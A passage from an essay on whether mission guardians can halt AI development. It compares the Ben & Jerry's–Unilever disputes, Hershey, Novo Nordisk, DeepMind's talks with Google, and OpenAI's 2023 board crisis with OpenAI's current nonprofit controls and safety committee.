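The agreement also restricted who could sue. Ben & Jerry's and two Unilever subsidiaries signed it, so once the sale closed, Unilever owned every party to the contract. Anyone else could enforce only the clauses that specifically gave them that right. Two named individuals could jointly enforce promises about jobs and a venture fund, and Unilever had to pay their reasonable legal fees. Individual directors could sue over appointments and removals. The agreement gave nobody a similar right to enforce the board's powers over the mission and the brand.

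### Twenty years of private disputes

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), gives the fullest account of what followed. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a related confidential arbitration, and the paper does not identify the side that called him.

Until 2021 the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements privately. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not. Ben & Jerry's supported causes such as action on climate change during this period. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they stopped the closure by objecting that it would hurt the local economy and conflict with the social mission. This episode is closer to a safety halt than the more famous later dispute, because by their account the directors made Unilever forgo a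 saving for the benefit of outsiders, even though it controlled operations.

### The Israeli license

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under license since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. On 19 July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

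At the chief executive's direction, the announcement included a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement," which the directors had not wanted. The same day, the directors told NBC that Unilever had violated the merger agreement. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law forbids a company that sells in Israel from refusing to sell in the settlements, so leaving the West Bank probably meant leaving Israel altogether.

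More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycotted Israel. New York's state pension fund announced it would sell its $111 million of Unilever shares, and Florida, Texas, Illinois, Arizona and others also divested. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the states' total divestment at almost $1 billion. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so the states sold less than 1% of the company, and other investors bought those shares.

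The boycott clearly damaged Unilever, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the fall in the company's share price. Gioino reports a drop of 8% in the first week and of more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion. Fried and Reiter put the loss at almost $10 billion over a very short period, about 30 times what Unilever had paid for Ben & Jerry's. But they note that Unilever published disappointing results at around the same time, and a news report they cite linked a 6% fall to rising commodity prices. Investors also disliked Unilever's failed bid for GSK's consumer health business in January 2022.

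### How Unilever got around the board

Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by making him the owner of the business, with permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Unilever thus got around the directors' attempt to end his license 11 months after their announcement and six months before the license was due to expire.

The board sued Unilever that July, after the transfer had closed. The merger agreement stated that any breach would cause irreparable damage, which courts normally must find before granting an emergency order. A federal judge still refused the order in August because he was not persuaded that such harm was likely. A similar clause may not be enough for an AI company's guardian to get a release stopped in time.

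In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later promised another $2 million a year to support Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever then rejected the groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued a second time, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and censoring the company's statements about Gaza. Unilever denied censoring anyone.

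In December 2025 Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company. As the new owner, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board.

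The second lawsuit has mostly failed. Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth in August 2026 (Stempel 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue (Inklebarger 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*), but found that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's." The directors could still sue for missed payments on their own behalf and challenge the new eligibility rules.

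Within a week, the company announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its charitable foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen objects that the company added the directors improperly, while its spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement.

The merger agreement protected the directors' right to choose their successors fairly well, but Magnum could still change the eligibility rules. If the new rules survive in court, an owner can remove a mission body's members without amending the clause that created the body. An AI company's charter should therefore require the mission body's consent to changes in term limits, qualifications, codes of conduct and board size, as well as in its formal powers.

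The guardians also need protection as individuals. The independent directors alleged that Unilever threatened to sue them personally. Magnum has since accused Mittal of abusive and unprofessional conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), and she is suing both companies for defamation. Someone who delays a $10 billion product launch could face similar pressure. A legal defense fund that the company cannot cut off would help them resist it.

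### Can guardians do too much?

Critics usually expect mission guardians to give in eventually, because the company needs money and the staff want their shares to rise. Fried and Reiter accept this risk but argue that guardians can also go too far. Society's benefit is too vague a goal for a contract to reward, and investors cannot replace guardians who pursue it badly. The guardians are "agents without principals." If they go too far, they can hurt investors and also provoke a reaction that leaves the mission worse off. The paper calls this "double trouble" and argues that it happened at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023.

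Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have paired outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count Anthropic as having avoided a public breakdown so far. Two failures in three cases are a warning, but three cases are too few to show how often such arrangements fail. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement also worked tolerably for two decades, longer than either OpenAI or Anthropic has existed.

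The directors probably left their cause worse off in Israel. But Ben & Jerry's itself stopped profiting from sales there, and the settlement brought money to causes the directors supported. They also may not have been pursuing the company's mission. Fried and Reiter argue that a boycott went beyond the company's historical concerns, such as sustainable farming, and that the articles called for a "nonpartisan" mission. An AI company's guardian who halts a model after a failed safety test would have a much clearer mandate.

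A safety halt would also provoke a different backlash from the one Unilever faced, since no state requires its pension funds to sell shares in a company that delays a product for safety. A halt would hurt an AI developer mainly through lost revenue, unpaid bills and departing staff, and the Ben & Jerry's dispute provides almost no evidence about these. Ice cream sales in Israel were a tiny part of Unilever's income, whereas a frontier model may bring in most of an AI developer's.

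Unilever's workaround is more relevant to AI. It transferred the business in Israel to someone the directors did not control, so it did not need to change their minds. If a board halted the release of a model, management could license the model to a cloud partner, or sell the weights to a new company that then hired the research team. A charter that forbids only the company's own release would leave these routes open. The charter should also cover licenses, transfers and access for partners, and the restriction should take effect at once rather than after 17 months.

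The Ben & Jerry's directors may also have failed because they had too little power. They could block a license but could not appoint the chief executive, run the company's website or stop Unilever from transferring the trademarks. If so, guardians need either full control or a much narrower role. Fried and Reiter can reply that OpenAI's nonprofit directors had full control and still failed, so whether full control would help depends partly on why those directors failed.

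Fried and Reiter's argument about rivals is a better reason to worry about long halts. They argue that if only one AI company has a guardian, its competitors will take up whatever it abandons. A guardian who halts because of a flawed test might send researchers and customers to less careful companies and make everyone less safe. Fried and Reiter favor letting a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic does. That would correct some mistakes, but investors could also use it against a justified halt that was costing them billions. Letting someone without shares correct the guardians would avoid this conflict of interest.

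### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, and uses its income from the company to support a school for children from poor families. Pennsylvania's attorney general supervises the trustees.

In July 2002 the trustees announced they were considering a sale to make the school's wealth less dependent on one company. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs, and the attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained a court order blocking a sale. The trustees gave up in September, and the price fell to $65. In a 2008 study, the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff argued that stopping the sale had cost shareholders, including the trust, a lot of money.

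In the Hershey case, the attorney general took less than two months to stop a sale that shareholders wanted, and they could not overrule him. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring also showed that officials who don't need investors' money can stand up to them. But the Hershey trustees themselves wanted to sell, so the case is not an example of a mission body giving up profit. The attorney general also had voters to please, and an attorney general who cared mainly about local jobs might well oppose a halt at an AI company.

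The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company that makes Ozempic. Its purposes include giving the company a stable basis for its business and funding medical research, hospital work and humanitarian projects. Fried and Reiter point out that nearly all of this depends on the company's profits, so the Foundation and ordinary shareholders mostly want the same thing.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's recent use of its power supports that point. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground in the American market for weight-loss drugs, the Foundation wanted better commercial results and demanded a larger change to the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors agreed to step down, and the Foundation's own chair took over as chair of the company.

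Hershey and Novo Nordisk show that a mission body can keep control for decades while the public buys shares. This control lasts partly because investors have little reason to fight it. A long safety halt would give them a reason, since it would cut the income that both they and the mission body's beneficiaries rely on. Mission bodies also control companies such as Bosch and Patagonia, but those companies have no outside investors who could object to a halt. An AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars can hardly do without such investors.

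### DeepMind asked too late

DeepMind, an AI lab in London, tried to get a body to protect its mission after it had already sold itself to Google, which paid a reported £400 million in January 2014. The founders reportedly secured promises that Google would set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use, but no independent body is known to have had the right to enforce these promises.

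DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. DeepMind's leaders told staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

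DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse Google's offer. By the time the talks over control of the lab ended, they depended on Google for money and computing power. DeepMind lost almost £500 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Google had very little to gain from giving up control of a lab it owned and paid for.

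An AI startup sells itself more gradually, but it also loses bargaining power as it comes to depend on its investors. It would do better to put a guardian's powers in its charter before the first very large funding round. However, Ben & Jerry's founders negotiated before they sold the company, and its directors still lost because Unilever controlled the chief executive and the money, and because the directors had no right of their own to sue over the mission.

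## Why did OpenAI's board lose in November 2023?

OpenAI's directors had roughly the independence that DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the whole business, and they chose their own successors. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board. Even Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion to it, could not appoint or remove a director. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, the directors' only obligation was to the mission of building safe AI that benefits everyone. Unlike the directors of Ben & Jerry's, they could also fire the chief executive.

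On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Five days later it agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had fired him gave up their seats.

### What the directors knew

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. She had believed the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors," The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, but the structure worked only if management kept the board informed. By late 2023 the directors doubted what Altman was telling them. According to reporting that Fried and Reiter cite, they had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, so they had no chance to halt it beforehand.

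Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. In testimony from October 2025, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. After several directors left in quick succession, the remaining six were Altman, Sutskever, the chair Greg Brockman, and three independent directors: McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

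The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with several of the other people the memo named, and he did not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. He now says that secondhand knowledge should have been "an invitation for further investigation."

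### From Friday to Wednesday

The four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted unanimously to dismiss Altman, and told him on a video call at noon on Friday. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company that day. Murati became interim chief executive. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples. Microsoft had a few minutes' warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that nobody ever gave him a clear reason for the dismissal, according to The Next Web.

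Microsoft publicly said it was committed to OpenAI and its new leadership, but privately it pressed for Altman's return, as did the venture firm Thrive Capital and other investors. McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup." OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would not survive without Altman, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said letting it die could not be the directors' duty. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission.

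The directors also tried to keep OpenAI running by talking to Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost as soon as they began.

On Sunday the directors told staff in a memo that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

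By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, although she had supplied most of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He later told the jury he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

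The board gave in on Wednesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. He rejoined the board the following March. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on and was joined by two new directors. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### Why the board believed the threat

Most of OpenAI's staff held equity they could rarely sell, and in November 2023 they were waiting for Thrive Capital to buy some of it. During the crisis, outside investors were backing out of buying staff shares and considering whether to value the whole company at zero. The Thrive sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

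Imagine an engineer who expects to sell $4 million of shares. She gets the money if Altman returns, but if he doesn't, the buyer may walk away and she may get nothing. Signing the letter makes the sale more likely to go ahead and carries little risk for her, since she has to leave only if the board refuses. She has this reason to sign even if she thinks the board was right about Altman. Each signature also makes the company more likely to collapse if the board holds out, which gives the next engineer more reason to sign, much as in a bank run.

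Microsoft's job offer made the threat much easier to carry out. Nadella testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. He said Microsoft had estimated that it could cost nearly $25 billion to hire Altman, his leadership team and many of the employees, and match their pay and equity. That is about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, and nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. Microsoft presumably preferred that Altman return to OpenAI, which would protect its investment without this expense. But it could afford to hire them, so the directors had to take the offer seriously.

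By 2023, Microsoft also held what Nadella described as an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own products. Microsoft could place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and had a say in major decisions that affected its use of the technology. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued much of the same work.

This undermines Toner's reply to the executives. A safety-minded board might reasonably let its company die if that would slow down dangerous research, but OpenAI's researchers would have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, with no mission guardian above them. The guardian in Weiss's hypothetical gave in to an investor because the alternative was no product at all. OpenAI's directors were in an even weaker bargaining position, because their alternative was roughly the same product under less supervision.

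The effect of Microsoft's control over OpenAI's computing power is harder to assess. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Semafor reported during the crisis that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft promised in 2023, with much of the money coming as cloud credits. Microsoft could therefore have withheld both cash and computing. There is no public evidence that it threatened to, but it may not have needed to, since the directors knew Microsoft owned the servers.

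Lawsuits were probably the weakest source of pressure. Reuters reported on the Monday that some investors were taking legal advice about suing the board. They would have had trouble finding a duty the directors had breached, because the directors owed their loyalty to the mission and investors had signed agreements accepting this. A director might still have worried about years of legal bills, but the staff's threat to leave was more immediate.

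### Was it the shares?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a general explanation for the board's defeat. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used the term "amoral drift" to describe how public companies gradually abandon their social commitments. A bidder offers shareholders a higher price because it plans to run the company less scrupulously. Each shareholder sells, reasoning that one vote won't change the outcome. Even before a bidder appears, managers who want to keep their jobs start to run the company as a bidder would.

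The chapter argues that private AI companies drift for a different reason. They can't afford to pay scarce engineers and cloud suppliers entirely in cash, so they pay partly in shares. Employees paid only a salary usually want their employer to be stable, since they could lose their jobs if a gamble failed and would earn nothing extra if it succeeded. Owning shares reverses this preference, and AI engineers have little fear of layoffs because they can easily find other work.

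These people, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders," can also cripple a company by leaving, which an ordinary shareholder can't do. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic took great care to protect their boards from investors, but then gave the people they most needed to keep the same motives as investors.

This fits the events at OpenAI fairly well, but so does loyalty, since many employees admired Altman or thought the company would do worse without him. Loyalty can't explain every signature, though. Murati signed, even though she later testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever also signed, although he had for a year wanted Altman gone.

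Sutskever's testimony also counts a little against the financial explanation. He said in his deposition that he had not worried that weekend about losing his equity. His stake is now worth about $7 billion, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). I wouldn't put much weight on this, because it is one very wealthy man's recollection two years later, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what the stake was worth at the time.

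The best test would be to check whether employees with more shares were more likely to sign, but no such breakdown seems to be public. Even if one were, 91% signed, so there would be little variation to explain.

The board's silence probably mattered a lot. Sutskever had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way," and he said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley that year. Toner had also published an October article criticizing OpenAI and praising Anthropic, which gave employees a reason to suspect her motives. Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

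The directors also didn't tell anyone that a particular model was dangerous. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that their concerns included lies, resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behavior. The memo did contain one specific safety complaint, that Altman had misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

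In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety. That conclusion may be too simple, since Sutskever's memo also said that Altman had created an environment unsuited to developing safe AI. But the board would have found that complaint much harder to explain to OpenAI's 770 employees than a failed safety test.

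The board probably lost because employees had shares at stake and it stayed silent about its reasons. The engineer with $4 million at stake might have accepted a delay, or even a loss, for a reason she found convincing. The board gave her no such reason, while Altman and Brockman were calling her colleagues.

### What a dismissal can tell us about a halt

The crisis is only indirect evidence about whether a board can halt AI development, because the board removed the chief executive but did not stop a training run, withhold a release or withdraw a model. ChatGPT stayed online throughout.

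In some ways a halt would be easier to sustain than Sam Altman's firing. Employees would keep their leader and their jobs, and the directors could cite a test result and say what would have to change before work resumed. A 90-day delay might postpone a share sale without destroying the company. But a halt costs money every day it lasts, and a chief executive who opposed it would still be running the company and talking to the staff.

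The dismissal matters most for cases where a chief executive refuses a board's order to halt development, because the board's last resort is then to fire them. Any later chief executive in a dispute with a board will know that when OpenAI's directors fired theirs, the dismissal lasted less than a week.

The directors had a clear right to dismiss Altman, and he lost his job at once, so the board did not lose for lack of authority. The nonprofit's powers were also durable in the narrow sense that nobody amended them that week, although the directors who had used them agreed to leave.

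Endurance failed first, because OpenAI was about to lose its engineers. Nothing suggests that it was also about to run out of cash. Enforcement then failed too. A board needs executives to carry out its decisions, but Murati, whom the directors had chosen to run the company, was texting Altman about how things were going and then signed the letter against them.

### Did the guardians do too much?

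Fried and Reiter see the crisis as a second case of double trouble, in which the directors nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and also set back their own cause. Fried told Gioino that he did not think the directors were bad people, only that they had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission." Altman kept his job, most of the directors who had worried about him lost theirs, and Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start competing companies. Gioino notes that neither company has a mission guardian.

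The directors do not seem to have got what they wanted. It is less clear that they harmed investors, since the employees' share sale went through three months later at an $80 billion valuation. Fried and Reiter write that the directors harmed investors "or at least endangered" them, and "endangered" seems more accurate.

The causes of the departures are also hard to determine. Sutskever said he left in May 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for advanced AI, testified that the replacement directors lacked the kind of safety experience their predecessors had. She left after OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team. Her account suggests that at least some of the damage came from the board's defeat rather than from its decision to act, and that she might have stayed if the directors had won.

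Fried and Reiter doubt that the crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors. They are probably right, because such directors would have consulted Microsoft before dismissing Altman, and Microsoft would have objected. But this arrangement would have avoided the crisis by keeping the board from acting against its largest investor's wishes, so it would not help a board that needed to order a halt its investors opposed.

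### Terms that might have changed the outcome

OpenAI could have protected the staff share sale with a contract that required the buyer to put its money in escrow and barred it from withdrawing because the board had dismissed an executive or halted a model. A buyer would want a discount for these terms. If it expected a 10% chance of a dispute before closing that would halve the company's value, it would offer about 5% less. The engineer would then receive $3.8 million instead of $4 million, regardless of who won the dispute.

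This would have removed one strong reason to sign the letter. But she would probably still own other shares whose price depended on Altman, and the cash would make it easier for her to resign. The protection would work best if the buyer paid in installments to people who stayed.

A more fundamental remedy would be to change how the company pays its staff. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests performance share units, which deliver more or fewer shares after about three years depending on whether the company has met its safety goals. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that the board might manipulate the measure, and that some harms would appear long after the shares had vested. It favors having an outside evaluator measure safety.

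A rapidly rising share price could also outweigh the adjustment. Suppose each share is worth $100, and an employee will get 1,200 shares if the company meets its safety goals and 800 if it doesn't. Meeting the goals pays $120,000. If an unsafe release would raise the price by 25%, the 800 shares would be worth $100,000, so the employee should prefer caution. But if the price rose in the same proportion as OpenAI's valuation did between its two staff sales, those 800 shares would be worth about $221,000.

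The company could instead pay more in cash. An extra $1 million a year for each of 770 employees would total $770 million annually, which a young company would have to borrow. The chapter describes two unusual kinds of debt for this purpose. One is a bond that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. The other pays low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting the shares of everyone who had pushed them to do so. However, few large investors would lend on such terms.

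Guaranteed computing capacity would have removed only one of the directors' worries. Even if Microsoft had promised to keep supplying OpenAI for a year regardless of who ran it, OpenAI would have had little use for the servers without its engineers, whom Microsoft was offering to hire.

A promise by Microsoft not to hire OpenAI's staff might have violated competition law, and it would not have stopped Google from hiring them. A better term would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's future technology if it hired more than, say, 50 OpenAI employees within a year of a dispute over control. Microsoft would then have had to choose between hiring the staff and keeping those rights, which would have made the staff's threat to leave together much less believable. Microsoft would have been very reluctant to sign such a term in 2023, when it was investing $10 billion. OpenAI had a better chance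 of getting it in 2019, when Microsoft was investing $1 billion and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

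## What can OpenAI's board and safety committee halt today?

The power to halt AI development at OpenAI now rests mainly on agreements the company made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, almost two years after its board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so both attorneys general could have objected to its restructuring. They agreed not to in return for commitments on control and safety. The California commitments are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract between the state and the nonprofit. Delaware attached very similar conditions to a statement of no objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them.

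### Class N shares

The nonprofit's 26% stake in the PBC that runs the business consists of ordinary shares, but its control comes from separate Class N shares. As long as the nonprofit holds those Class N shares, its board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can also remove them.

The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its governance guidelines
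- change its stated mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

Other shareholders can retaliate against directors who support a halt only by voting to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, removing a director takes the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's shares, and shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. On the October 2025 figures, if the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it, and Microsoft could block it by also voting its 27% against. If a removal succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacement, so the other shareholders couldn't install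 their own director.

Dismissing a chief executive who defies a halt may have become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports evidence from David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, that two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors must now agree. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The new rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors voted against him, but it would protect a chief executive with a more divided board.

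### Release, training and withdrawal

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even when a model has stayed within OpenAI's own risk limits.

The California agreement also obliges the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. If that right covers each release, the PBC needs the committee's approval before releasing a model, so the committee doesn't have to notice a problem and intervene in time.

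The PBC's charter supports these powers by requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Unlike directors of an ordinary PBC, OpenAI's directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests on these matters.

Under this rule, a director could still oppose a delay by arguing that it would let a less careful rival take the lead, or that the lost revenue would have paid for safety research. Both are arguments about the mission, and a court would have trouble telling whether the director believed them or was worried about the share price. Not For Private Gain (2026) also points out in its September assessment that OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a safety and security matter. Executives might call a decision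 to shorten testing a scheduling matter and keep it away from the committee.

The committee's power over training is much less certain. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment," and development would normally include training. But the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release. A manager who wanted to continue a training run could argue that the committee can halt releases but not training. The committee could reply that a training pause is also a safety measure, and that its approval right covers any risky action by the PBC. OpenAI has not published the contract that creates this right or the September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority, either of which might settle the question.

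Withdrawing a released model raises a similar but smaller doubt, because ending customers' access to it is at least close to halting its release.

Two other OpenAI documents deal with stopping development. The first, the OpenAI Charter, is a statement of principles separate from the company's corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Both states made the PBC adopt these principles, but Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would have to be in the corporate charter to be legally binding.

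The other is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for deciding when a model is safe enough. It commits the company to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability in certain dangerous fields. In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and with European rules. OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for violating the narrower framework, but that framework omits the promise to stop development. OpenAI may therefore face smaller penalties for breaking that promise than for breaking its other safety commitments.

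### Why investors can't rewrite the terms alone

OpenAI's investors and managers can't renegotiate the California agreement among themselves, as they could an ordinary financing contract. The state is a party, and the agreement ends only if both the state and the nonprofit consent in writing. A San Francisco court settles any dispute between them about its terms. Delaware law also partly gives the public a representative, because the state's attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity."

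The attorneys general can also use their general authority over charities, which doesn't require an investor to sue first or anyone to own 2% of the shares. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, or if the nonprofit kept PBC directors who undermined the mission.

But the states didn't obtain a veto over every change. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a material reduction in the rights of Class N shares. The notice must include all material facts, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. If the attorney general still objects after the 21 days, the agreement doesn't let him block the change on his own, so he would have to negotiate or go to court.

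The nonprofit must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's powers, but there is no minimum notice period. It must also send the state any material amendment to the approval-right contract "promptly," which may mean after signing. The state would have a reasonable case against an amendment that effectively eliminated the right, because OpenAI promised to provide it. A subtler amendment, such as one that narrowed the definition of a safety matter, would be harder to challenge.

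California also has economic reasons to avoid a halt. Its agreement with OpenAI mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits, and includes a promise to keep the company's headquarters in the state. If a halt threatened those jobs, an elected official might feel some of the same pressure as a director. The agreement also binds the attorney general's office, so a later attorney general could agree to end it.

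### The same people on two boards

The nonprofit could respond to a defiant PBC board by removing its directors or suing to enforce the approval right. This is a major advantage over the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who could not sue in the company's name. But when the restructuring took effect, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so nearly all of them would be deciding whether to take action against a board they belonged to.

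OpenAI could fairly argue that the overlap creates little legal conflict over safety, because the mission has to come first on both boards. But a director who has spent six months approving budgets and partnerships for a launch will probably find it harder to oppose that launch than someone who has never worked on it. The states require annual training for directors who serve on both boards, which may help them remember whose interests they represent but won't make them independent of their earlier decisions.

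Both states therefore required that, within a year of the restructuring (by late October 2026), a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July, OpenAI instead added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both companies are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

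The most promising appointment was Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board and the safety committee in September. While working at OpenAI, which he left in 2021, he helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary.

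Christiano's statement refers only to the nonprofit's board. If he doesn't also sit on the PBC's board, his appointment satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires only two separate directors. But California requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, which, read literally, could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. The state probably cares more about having a second independent person than about when that person joined, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it accepts Christiano.

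### What the committee gets to hear

Kolter can attend all the PBC's board and committee meetings, and he receives the same information as its directors. But an executive who hides a failed safety test from the directors can also hide it from Kolter without breaching the clause that gives him this access.

The PBC must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable. The committee could use this broader right to have its own engineers read test results and monitoring logs, but there is little sign that it has done so. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the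 nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

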